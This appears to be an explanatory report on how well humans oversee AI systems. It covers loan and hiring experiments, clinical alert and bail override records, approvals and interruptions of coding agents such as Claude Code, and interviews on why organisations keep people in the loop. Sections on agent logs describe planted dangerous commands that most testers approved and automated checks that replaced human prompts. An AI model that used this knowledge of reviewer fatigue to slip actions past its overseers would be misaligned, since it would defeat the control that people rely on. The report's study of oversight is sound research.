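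They first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. As a substitute for job performance, applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. As a substitute for loan repayment, they chose how much experimental money, if any, to return to a lender. Each received 100 units, worth about €4.30, which grew to 300 before they chose. On average they returned 108.

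The researchers used these results to train two types of model. The "generic" type predicted performance from gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" type left out gender and nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Finally, the professionals each chose between the two applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with one of the models. Those with a model saw a plus or minus grade for each characteristic, so a professional using the generic AI could see that it gave credit for being male. The researchers had also told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

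Without AI, professionals tended to favour women and Germans over otherwise similar applicants. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the bias by nationality remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians, so their review did not remove the model's bias, even though they knew about it.

Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They would have reached the same rate by following the AI in one decision out of ten and tossing a coin for the rest. The analysts in Anthropic's trial deferred far more often, perhaps because their agent did the work and argued for its conclusions, while this AI only displayed grades.

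A biased model can cause discrimination even if overseers do not simply follow it, because its influence, though small, always favours the same group. If a credit model's bias toward men changed five in every hundred decisions, a loan officer would hardly notice, but it would change 500 decisions over 10,000 applications.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that overseers were averse to algorithms and overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, but their results only partly support this. Professionals who said they preferred a certain type of applicant did tend to choose that type, but this tendency was equally strong with a fair AI, a generic AI or no AI.

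The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed, and most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. They earned nothing for treating applicants equally. The experiment therefore shows how overseers act when a warning about discrimination competes with a reward for performance, which is similar to the situation in many banks. It can't show what they would do if their employer also rewarded fairness.

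Of the four conditions for effective oversight, these professionals had the power to choose differently and some knowledge of the bias, but they may have lacked the intention. Interviews with 13 of them support this reading, since they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

Gaube and colleagues cite earlier work, by Green and Chen in 2019, as evidence that human oversight can introduce both inaccuracy and bias. The Joint Research Centre's contribution was to test professionals in the fields concerned and to compare a biased model with one that its designers had tried to make fair.

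### Whether people and AI do better together

Catching errors is a less demanding goal than synergy, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than a hundred studies and found that, on average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two alone.

How good such results look depends on the comparison. Suppose a loan officer alone is right 80% of the time, a credit model alone 90%, and the officer using the model 86%. The officer is six percentage points more accurate with the model than without it, but four points less accurate than the model alone. A software company could truthfully advertise the six-point gain, but anyone deciding whether to add a reviewer to an automated system needs to know about the four-point loss.

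In-Mind summarises the research in similar terms. Where AI exceeds human expertise, people using AI may do slightly better than people alone, but they tend to make the AI's decisions less accurate. People sometimes rely on AI too much and sometimes too little, and they find it harder to tell good outputs from bad ones as systems improve.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review, describes physicians who dismiss accurate AI suggestions that conflict with their first impression and accept wrong ones that agree with it. On this account, a doctor's errors and the AI's can reinforce each other, because the doctor is most likely to accept a wrong answer from the AI when already leaning toward it.

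Expertise does not always protect against this. The Transmitter also reports a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used an automated aid. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result fits the idea that an aid can do the most harm to the most skilled readers, because their unaided judgement is better than its advice.

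Overseers also succeed in some cases. An article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine on human oversight cites operators who took over from self-driving cars in time and child welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. A bank cannot determine from an average over a hundred studies whether its own officers resemble the child welfare experts or the people who made the AI's results worse.

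Average accuracy also ignores how harmful each error is, so a reviewer who lowers it may still be worth having.

### Remedies

Researchers have proposed several ways to make overseers better at catching errors. Each addresses a different point at which checking breaks down.

| Remedy | What a loan officer would do | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Read why the model gave a score | Not seeing that the model relied on a bad reason |
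| First judgement | Record a decision before seeing the score | Accepting the score without thinking |
| Planted errors | Review files that include known faults, with feedback | Attention that fades after many correct scores |
| Training | Practise on cases with known answers | Not knowing what to check |

#### Explanations

Explaining algorithms to overseers has had disappointing results. The researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of using it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the explanations showed the credit that the generic AI gave for gender and nationality, yet its recommendations still shifted decisions. However, that experiment did not test the effect of explanations, because both AI groups received them,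 and professionals might have discriminated more without them.

An explanation can only help someone who can recognise a bad reason and is willing to act when they see one. If a loan officer reads that a model lowered a score because of the applicant's postcode, the officer has to know why that might be a problem and have something better to base the decision on.

#### Forming a view first

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that make people think about a problem before or while they receive AI advice. For example, software might hide a credit score until a loan officer has entered a provisional decision. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that such features can reduce over-reliance on AI. For the same purpose, De Jong and colleagues later used partial explanations, which leave the user to supply some of the reasoning.

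Reducing over-reliance is worthwhile only if it prevents more errors than it causes by making people reject correct advice. The physicians who dismissed accurate suggestions were sticking to their first impressions, and requiring them to write those impressions down could make them even less willing to change their minds. An experiment on this remedy should therefore count how often people reject correct advice as well as how often they accept wrong advice.

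Kahn (2025) describes in *Fortune* a result that seems to favour letting the AI go first. Diagnoses were best when ChatGPT diagnosed first and doctors gave a second opinion after seeing its diagnosis. When the doctors went first and ChatGPT gave the second opinion, diagnoses were worse than ChatGPT's alone.

But reversing the order also changed who made the final decision. The doctors may have done better in the first arrangement because they were correcting the AI, not because they had seen its answer before forming their own. To separate these explanations, a researcher would let doctors in both groups make the final decision but have only one group write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

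#### Planted errors

Dissanayake and colleagues tested whether overseers check an AI's output more carefully after seeing it fail. Participants caught about 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after, so on average the failure made no difference.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after the visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a failure briefly restores attention and that a single success may dull it again, though they call the evidence preliminary.

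Even that is open to doubt. If attention had simply worn off, the hit rate should have fallen back to about 39%, its level before any failure, not to 9%. Only six people had a correct task in between, and they may have been unusually weak at finding defects or happened to get harder ones.

If the effect is real but lasts for only one case, planting errors would do little to keep overseers alert. For example, if an officer normally catches 39% of wrong scores but catches 50% directly after a planted error, planting an error in every tenth file would raise the officer's average only to about 40%. Planted errors would still be useful for measuring the hit rate, and feedback on them might teach officers what to look for.

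*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a protocol for testing whether reviewers catch a planted error. It is meant for assessing AI judgement in science, but much of it would suit human overseers. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified version, and introduces one known change. Reviewers then see the altered version with either a neutral request or an explicit instruction to audit it. They must show where it goes wrong by quoting the evidence and redoing the calculation.

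Comparing the neutral request with the explicit audit would be especially useful to a bank. If officers catch 40% of planted errors in ordinary work and 80% when told to search for them, they can recognise most errors but are not looking for them. If they catch 40% both times, telling them to look harder won't help, and they need better information or more skill.

#### Feedback and training

The largest improvement in the programming study came after participants saw the results of their first three tasks. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. Their checks were better targeted, and they more often understood what the results meant, though they were no more likely to do extra checks than before. One participant had expected to pass all three tasks but began looking for traps after learning that one had failed.

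Everyone received this feedback, so there was no comparison group to show how much people would have improved through practice alone. Average confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09. If feedback did cause the improvement, it did so without making people noticeably less confident, and a confidence questionnaire would not have detected the benefit.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends training, clear guidelines on overrides, and data that shows decision-makers their own performance and possible biases. Professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre had asked for some of this, complaining that they never learned whether their decisions were right. These proposals are reasonable, but the study did not test them, since no group in the experiment received training or feedback.

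A bank would find it harder to give loan officers feedback, because it may not learn for years, if ever, whether a loan decision was right. Planting errors is one of the few ways to give officers prompt feedback, because the right answer is already known.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

Errors are far more common in most experiments than at work. In the programming study, the agent's code was faulty in four of the six tasks, and two of those failures were obvious. A loan officer whose credit model is wrong 5% of the time has much less reason to expect an error in the next file, and would probably catch a smaller share of errors than a similar officer in an experiment.

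Low stakes have the opposite effect. One programmer said the tasks felt unimportant and they would check more when the consequences were serious. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's banking task earned €4.40 on average, and their choices did not affect real customers. It is hard to know how far these two differences cancel out.

Short sessions also make it hard to see how overseers' motivation changes. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, 41 for each of two exercises, which left about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that used their judgement, such as concentrating on borderline cases or on the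 kinds of answer the AI tended to grade too generously.

The participants wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution to the result, and contact with other overseers. A 20-minute exercise can't show what happens when an employer ignores these wishes for a year. An overseer who performs well in a short trial may stop trying in a job that consists of confirming software's output.

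Experiments often also remove the overseer's main advantage, which is knowing relevant things that the AI does not. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately limited their models to information that the professionals could also see, which made the comparison cleaner but left the professionals with no relevant information of their own. In interviews, the professionals saw their value in assessing an applicant's particular situation and personal qualities, which six characteristics on a screen could not convey. The German caseworker who arranged for manual processing of a mortgage application from a couple on parental leave may have been using this kind of knowledge.

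Researchers could test that advantage in a laboratory by giving overseers an extra document that changes the right answer, such as an employer's letter confirming when an applicant will return to work. If the overseers still did worse than the model, they would have failed under conditions that favoured them.

Most experiments also test one person judging one output at a time, so they leave out systemic oversight. The gender bias in the Joint Research Centre's experiment became visible only when the researchers combined nearly 17,000 choices.

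## Records from systems in use: overrides, approvals and review time

Many AI systems log what people do with their output. At a bank, the log might record which scores an officer accepted or overrode, how long each file stayed open, which cases the officer escalated and when anyone stopped the system. These entries come from real work and don't depend on anyone's memory or wish to look responsible. But most logs do not record which outputs were wrong.

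Readers can learn very little from an override rate without that information. Officer A in the table is the less accurate reviewer from the earlier loan example, with 50 wrong decisions in 1,000. Officer B reviews the same decisions, and each officer overrides 68 of them.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected | 30 | 45 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 38 | 23 |
| Wrong decisions missed | 20 | 5 |
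| Errors left after review | 58 | 28 |

Officer B removes nearly half of the model's errors and Officer A adds to them, yet both have an override rate of 6.8%.

### Clinical alerts

Hospitals have some of the most complete records, because prescribing software has long warned doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. Many of these warnings come from fixed rules, not AI. The software also checks the doctor's decision, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement in human oversight. An override here means the doctor dismisses the warning and carries on with the prescription.

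*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites older research that found override rates of 49–96% for drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. Doctors may have been right to ignore many of these alerts. The same paper describes a medical centre that produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant on later review. A doctor who judged every alert there correctly would have overridden about 92% of them. However, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains, constant false alarms make overriding a habit, so doctors also dismiss alerts that matter.

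Figures for AI are scarcer. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a review of 50 studies, found only four that reported how often staff overrode alerts; the rates were 12–38%. In the Kenyan newborn-care project, the software logged every override, and specialists judged 12 of 118 recommendations incorrect. But *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* did not assess whether staff had accepted the recommendations that the specialists reviewed. Matching the 12 incorrect recommendations to the log would have given a rough estimate of how often staff overrode incorrect advice.

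An entry marked "override" does not always mean disagreement. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* analysed 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of them (60%). In 650 of those cases, they selected a reason saying they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient, so most were gathering information before deciding. A bank's log could have the same problem if it used one code for both "I disagree with this score" and "I need another document".

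Override rates also depend on the cases. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts from 2020 to 2024 about patients whose genes affect how they process common painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% overall, but the rate ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. It was 60% for patients whose records showed previous use of such painkillers and 4% for the rest. Doctors may have reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug safely could take it again. If so, differences in override rates between departments would partly reflect how many of their patients had taken these painkillers before.

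#### How the software's rules shape the record

The design of the software can matter more than the people using it. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, examined 123,914 prescriptions that a rule-based system at a Shanghai hospital flagged in 2024. The system had three levels of alert:

- At the reminder level, doctors could carry on without changing anything, and 1% of prescriptions were stopped.
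- At the warning level, they had to revise the prescription or give a reason, and 54% were stopped.
- At the mandatory level, they had to revise it, and 97% were stopped.

The levels also covered different kinds of problem, so the extra effort of giving a reason may not explain the whole difference.

The same records show that a prescription could be approved without a pharmacist's decision. When a pharmacist was online, the system sent them warning-level prescriptions that a doctor had justified in writing. If the pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds, the system allowed the prescription. Of 1,384 prescriptions sent to pharmacists, 295 timed out, and 221 of those went ahead. In a log of final results alone, these 221 would look the same as prescriptions that a pharmacist had read and approved.

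Pharmacists who objected could not always prevent a prescription. They disapproved 220 prescriptions, but doctors could reject an objection by giving a reason, and did so 60 times. The hospital issued 58 of those 60 prescriptions. Under the four conditions for effective oversight, these pharmacists had limited causal power.

A correction rate can also rise while the number of corrections falls. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier study of hospital inpatients in which flagged orders fell from 540,000 in 2022 to 79,514 in 2024, while the share that doctors modified rose from 8.6% to 31.9%. If that share refers to flagged orders, doctors made about 46,000 changes in 2022 and 25,000 in 2024. Doctors may have been writing fewer bad orders, which would be an improvement, but the higher rate does not show that they were.

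### Child-welfare screening during a scoring fault

A software fault produced some of the best field evidence on whether overseers catch errors. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a statistical tool for staff who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which to "screen in", or send for investigation. The tool gave each call a risk score from 1 to 20 and labelled the most serious cases "mandatory", although staff could still decline to investigate if a supervisor agreed.

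For a time, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs, often by using zero in place of information that was in the county's records. Researchers could later work out the score that staff should have seen. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used these corrected scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* to analyse 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017.

Staff screened in 66% of the calls that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They were therefore more likely to override a wrong label than a right one, but they still followed most of the wrong ones.

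Staff did better when the tool underestimated the risk. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The investigations suggest these were good decisions, because more than half of the investigated calls with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated calls in that range.

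Staff appear to have used the score along with other evidence, rather than ignoring the tool and relying on what they already knew. Their decisions changed when the county introduced it. The share of calls they screened in stayed at about 45%, but among calls that deserved the mandatory label, the share screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons for this success. Staff could still hear the caller's account and open the county's original records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Similarly, a loan officer might notice that a model had missed an applicant's past defaults if the credit file was on the screen and the officer knew how to read it. It is unclear whether staff trained with the tool from the start would do as well.

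The study measures errors against the corrected score, which is only a prediction. A call worker who overrode a correctly calculated score may have had a good reason, such as something the caller said. The evidence is also old and concerns a simple statistical tool, so it may not apply to AI that produces fluent explanations for its mistakes.

### Judges and risk assessments

In much of the United States, judges use a risk score to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that judges followed the recommendations of one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment, 70% of the time. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a randomised trial of the same tool, found that its recommendations did not make a judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. When the judge and the tool disagreed,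 the tool was usually harsher.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides a real case similar to the example of the two loan officers. It studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of recommendations to detain one.

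A judge may override the algorithm because they are more lenient, not because they predict better. To distinguish leniency from predictive skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, for example, the researchers compared how many of them missed a court date or were arrested again with an estimate of how many would have done so if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

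On average, the judges' overrides raised this misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by tossing a coin when they departed from its ranking. The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so the override rate could not have been used to identify which judges were improving decisions.

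The better and worse judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. The worse judges gave too much weight to details that predicted little, such as an address in another state. They also released fewer people in their next cases after hearing that an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The drop reached about 12 percentage points. The better judges did not react this way. In a survey, they placed more importance on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and less on race.

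These results suggest that an organisation should not necessarily give every overseer the same freedom to override. If a bank could reliably identify the officers with a good record, it could let them override the model on their own authority and ask the others to get a second opinion.

### When the right answer is unknown

Logs contain results only for the cases that somebody approved, because nobody learns whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid or what a detained defendant would have done on release.

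Suppose a credit model rejects 100 applicants and a loan officer approves 20 of them anyway, 15 of whom repay. The officer has corrected 15 wrong rejections, but the share of all wrong rejections this represents depends on how many of the other 80 applicants would have repaid. It is 100% if none of them would have, and 16% (15 of 95) if all of them would have. The bank cannot tell from its records where the true rate falls between these two figures.

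Angelova and colleagues faced the same problem. Under the most and least favourable assumptions about how detained defendants would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. They could estimate the share at 90% because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random. Lenient judges released many defendants similar to those strict judges detained, and the behaviour of those released indicated what the detained defendants would have done.

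This method requires an assumption about defendants whom even the most lenient judges would not release, and it assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. That city's law required this, but some judges may have had other aims. The results were similar under several alternative assumptions. A bank could use the same method if it assigned applications to officers at random and some officers approved a much larger share than others.

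Acceptance rates can be much easier to interpret when the correct answer is known. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a test on stored images, clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 cases. Their final diagnosis was correct in 96% of the 395 cases where they accepted the AI's suggestion, but in only 32% of the 104 where they rejected it. These clinicians would have made fewer mistakes by accepting the AI's suggestions more often, yet a log from ordinary practice would have shown a 79% acceptance rate, which could look like excessive trust in the AI.

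### Approvals and interruptions of AI agents

AI agents produce unusually detailed records because software logs each action and each user response. Most of the published data concerns programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally prompted users before running a command or changing a file, and users can also interrupt it while it works.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. People may find a plan easier to judge than a single command, or may have more preferences about how to approach a task. The difference suggests that an organisation could get more scrutiny by asking for approval less often, at points where the reviewer has a real choice.

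The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people still saw. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped all permission checks. When users switch off prompts, the log records no approvals, so the approval rate understates how much the agent did without review.

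Most commands are harmless, so users could have a high approval rate even if they check carefully. Anthropic tested this by planting one dangerous command in each session of a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Combining the 13.6% with the 3% of ordinary prompts that users rejected gives a sensitivity of roughly 0.8, compared with 2.0 for the less accurate loan officer in the earlier examples. This comparison is rough because the testers were different people from the ordinary users and were not working on their own projects.

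Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Human testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed, so a person as a second check would have added very little in this test. But Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the automated check blocked in the experiment, which is also needed to apply the break-even rule. The company also has a commercial interest in agents that work longer without interruption.

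#### Experienced users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

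Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action (in-the-loop control) to monitoring and stepping in when needed (on-the-loop control). That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Someone who approves each action has less need to interrupt, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks that go wrong more often. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow or doing too much (17%).

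Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that 73% of them had a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for actions in the simplest tasks and 67% for those in complex ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Claude made these classifications from limited information, and customers might have reviewed the results later in ways Anthropic could not see.

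#### Corrections after the fact

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions that open-source programmers had agreed to share. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and in another 45.7% they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure afterwards. Counting only interruptions would therefore miss about nine-tenths of these interventions.

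Accepting more of an agent's work did not mean the work was better. In sessions where the agent wrote practically all the final code, users kept 65% of what it produced, compared with 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. But the code from the first kind of session introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line. Baumann and colleagues suggest that users may have kept more because the output suited them better or because they checked it less. The programmers were early adopters, and an AI model classified most of their messages, so the percentages may differ elsewhere.

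An agent's log can also help a reviewer find where a task went wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on benchmark tasks. The error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the final failure, but the agents usually did nothing about it. Someone reading the log might have caught the error in time, whereas checking only the finished result would have been too late.

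#### Step limits and human evaluation

Outside programming, the best-known figures come from what developers report. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and focused on 86 systems in regular use or pilot trials. Of these systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied on human evaluation.

Because every question was optional, the 68% comes from 60 systems and the 74% from 31. Even with random sampling, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 56–79% and 57–86%, and many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks or from events about agents. The survey ended in October 2025, so the limits may have changed as agents have improved.

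The results suggest that organisations were keeping agents under fairly close control, but neither figure is an override rate or shows how many errors people caught. Ten steps could include one harmless search or several payments. "Human evaluation" includes experts who test a system during development as well as staff who approve its actions in use, and respondents could choose more than one method of evaluation.

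The survey offers limited support for another explanation of human control, that agents cannot yet work reliably alone. When asked about their main challenge in development, 38% of respondents named technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% named compliance and 3% named governance. In interviews, teams said unreliability was their main reason for restricting agents. A bank might therefore keep a person in the loop because its agent makes mistakes, whatever the law requires. But reliability overlaps with security and ethics, since an unreliable agent can also leak data or treat a customer unfairly.

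### Before and after a change

To test the driver argument, researchers need records that show what happened when ethical, security or compliance pressure changed. The closest examples come from courts, and they do not fit the argument well.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studies bail judges in competitive partisan elections, who face more public scrutiny as voting approaches. Just before an election, this pressure made judges seeking another term much more likely to follow, rather than override, the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates barely changed, so overriding the algorithm less often did not make the judges' decisions noticeably better.

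According to *Algorithmic Help* (2023), an article in the research newsletter Plausibly Exogenous, judges in Kentucky already saw defendants' risk scores before June 2011. After that date, they also received a recommendation for lenient bail when a defendant's score fell below a cut-off. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that these recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The scores had not changed, so the judges had no new information about the defendants. Albright's explanation is that a mistake harms the judge less when the judge can point to a recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime.

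Loan officers under scrutiny from regulators might follow a model for the same reason, in which case compliance pressure would reduce human control.

People can also review few decisions even when the law makes them responsible for doing so. Since 2018, Chinese regulations have made pharmacists primarily responsible for reviewing prescriptions. Yet at the Shanghai hospital in 2024, pharmacists reviewed only 1.1% of the prescriptions that the system flagged. They may have checked others when dispensing the drugs, and the rules they wrote for the software are a form of systemic oversight. Without records from before 2018, it is impossible to tell whether the regulations increased their involvement.

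The hospital's records include one clear change of policy, in April 2024, when pharmacists revised the dosage rule for a nasal spray that doctors often prescribe to children. The system had been flagging two to four of these prescriptions a month, and in May it flagged 3,022. The share of all flagged prescriptions that were stopped rose from 22% in March to 40% in May.

Most of the apparent improvement in how doctors responded to alerts came from the new rule. Over the year, 85% of the flagged spray prescriptions were stopped. If that rate held in May, about 24% of the other flagged prescriptions were stopped that month, almost the same as in March. By December, the overall share had fallen to 33%, about the level expected from the trend before the change. A bank that changed its model or rules just as a new law took effect could easily mistake a similar shift for an effect of the law.

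Security concerns can reduce the use of human approval as well as increase it. In August 2026, Anthropic began making its automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, citing evidence that people missed dangerous commands. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves. The new default is evidence against the argument that security concerns increase human control, while the recommendation supports it, so a test of that argument would have to measure control separately for routine and high-stakes actions.

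Few published records appear to cover the periods before and after a data breach or attack. The AI Act's duties for credit models do not begin until December 2027, so a bank that wants to measure their effect should already be logging how many scores its officers examine, how long they spend and which decisions they reverse.

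## Interviews and case reports: why organisations add, keep or drop human control

System records can show that people reviewed fewer decisions after a change, but rarely why. Researchers can interview the people who build or oversee AI systems, and inquiries can require officials to explain what they did. Neither source is neutral, because managers may give the reason that sounds most responsible, and an inquiry usually starts only after something has gone badly wrong.

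### Reasons for keeping people involved

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. The practitioners worked in fields such as defence, energy, banking and telecoms, and either used generative AI to build software or put it into their products. Nearly all said a human in the loop was the current default, and many expected people to move from in the loop to on the loop later. Their reasons for keeping people in the loop varied widely.

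A consultant on underwater robots for the energy industry wanted people in the loop at the start and thought companies could "incrementally release the human" as their confidence grew. The consultant had seen engineers extend the autonomy of a $5 million vehicle without repeating the usual tests. The vehicle went off course during a controlled trial and triggered its emergency stop. On this view, human control makes up for a lack of evidence that the system is reliable, so companies should reduce it as the evidence improves.

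An architect of defence surveillance systems instead cited national law, which makes a human responsible for lethal decisions. The organisation therefore could not move people on the loop, however good the technology became. This is some of the clearest interview evidence that compliance can determine human control. The architect also expected the law to change quickly in an active conflict, and human control might then disappear.

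A retail bank's policy required a human in the loop for every AI system. The bank's engineering lead admitted that this slowed it down, but described it as a deliberate trade for lower risk. The interview does not show how often the bank's reviewers catch errors.

Concerns about data can also lead organisations to add controls without adding reviewers. The head of a government digital platform said the country had no real AI legislation and about 94% of the development staff used generative AI every day. The team nevertheless made a rule that the language model must never receive citizens' raw personal data, and masked the data first. A study that measured only human review would find that this team's concern had no effect.

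#### Business reasons

Organisations also oversee AI because they want it to make money. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Salgado-Criado, 2025) draws on interviews in 2023 with ten managers in Spain, mostly about pricing, forecasting and marketing systems at airlines, hotels, shops and banks. One retail chain's algorithm maximised profit margins, so staff changed it directly when shops needed to clear unsold stock. A hotel company adjusted an algorithm that chose photographs for travel websites because its choices sold rooms but did not suit the brand. At a bank, a model classified a sarcastic complaint as "joyful" when the customer was about to leave.

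The managers had these commercial reasons for oversight whether or not a law required it. They assigned this oversight to a person in every case, mainly so that someone would be accountable.

Salgado-Criado deliberately chose mostly low-risk systems, because compliance tends to dominate what managers say about high-risk ones. Only the banking managers were responsible for systems that the AI Act treats as high-risk. The interviews therefore cannot show that business goals matter more than compliance. But they show that an organisation can exercise a lot of human control under little ethical, security or legal pressure, so these pressures cannot be the only reason for it.

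### Concern without control

Ethical and security concerns do not seem to be enough to produce human control. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, most of them in technology companies that already used AI in their core business. Eight raised the problem of too few humans in the loop, and ten raised the risk of automating too much.

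McCormack and colleagues list which participants raised each point, which allows a rough comparison. Of the six participants who described a conflict between fairness and profit, two also said that there were too few humans in the loop, compared with six of the other nine. Participants who saw an ethical conflict were therefore less likely to report a shortage of oversight, which fits the driver argument if their companies had responded by adding reviewers. But with 15 participants, a difference this large could easily arise by chance. The lists also include only what came up in conversation, so someone who did not mention a shortage may still have seen one.

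Some participants thought that a legal requirement would make companies oversee AI when concern had not. Two wanted the law to require companies to appoint people to oversee AI, and some compared this role to the data protection officer that the GDPR requires in many organisations. Participants also described companies that had set up AI councils only after they had started using AI. These accounts fit the idea that compliance increases formal oversight, though a council could meet regularly without examining any AI outputs.

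The participants also worried that reviewers might not be impartial. One argued that a reviewer who owned shares in the company could not weigh profit against ethics fairly. Two pointed out that reviewers could introduce biases of their own.

### Cost and speed

AI can produce more cases at little extra cost, but a person needs time to review each one. Suppose a loan officer spends seven and a half hours a day reviewing 100 AI-written loan assessments, or four and a half minutes on each. If the AI starts to produce 1,000 assessments a day, the bank can hire nine more officers, review only a tenth of the assessments, or give the officer 27 seconds for each. Hiring more officers and shortening the reviews both let the bank say that a person reviews every loan, but shortening the reviews is cheaper.

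Several practitioners interviewed by Bosch and colleagues said that AI produces work faster than people can check it. One, who leads the development of crew-planning software for airlines, described AI output that was right about eight times in ten. Someone had to check all ten results because nobody knew in advance which two were wrong. Of the 15 people McCormack and colleagues interviewed, 13 described a rush to adopt AI without properly considering the risks.

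Workers' representatives have reason to worry about the same pressure, because employers use AI to select and assess workers. For *Stakeholder-specific adoption of AI in HRM*, Malin, Fleiß and Thalmann (2025) held three workshops with a group of 12 current and prospective representatives. The group ranked continuous accuracy checks first and human oversight second among organisational requirements for AI in personnel management. They wanted people to be able to overrule the system at every step, and doubted that companies would keep to internal agreements unless an outside body checked.

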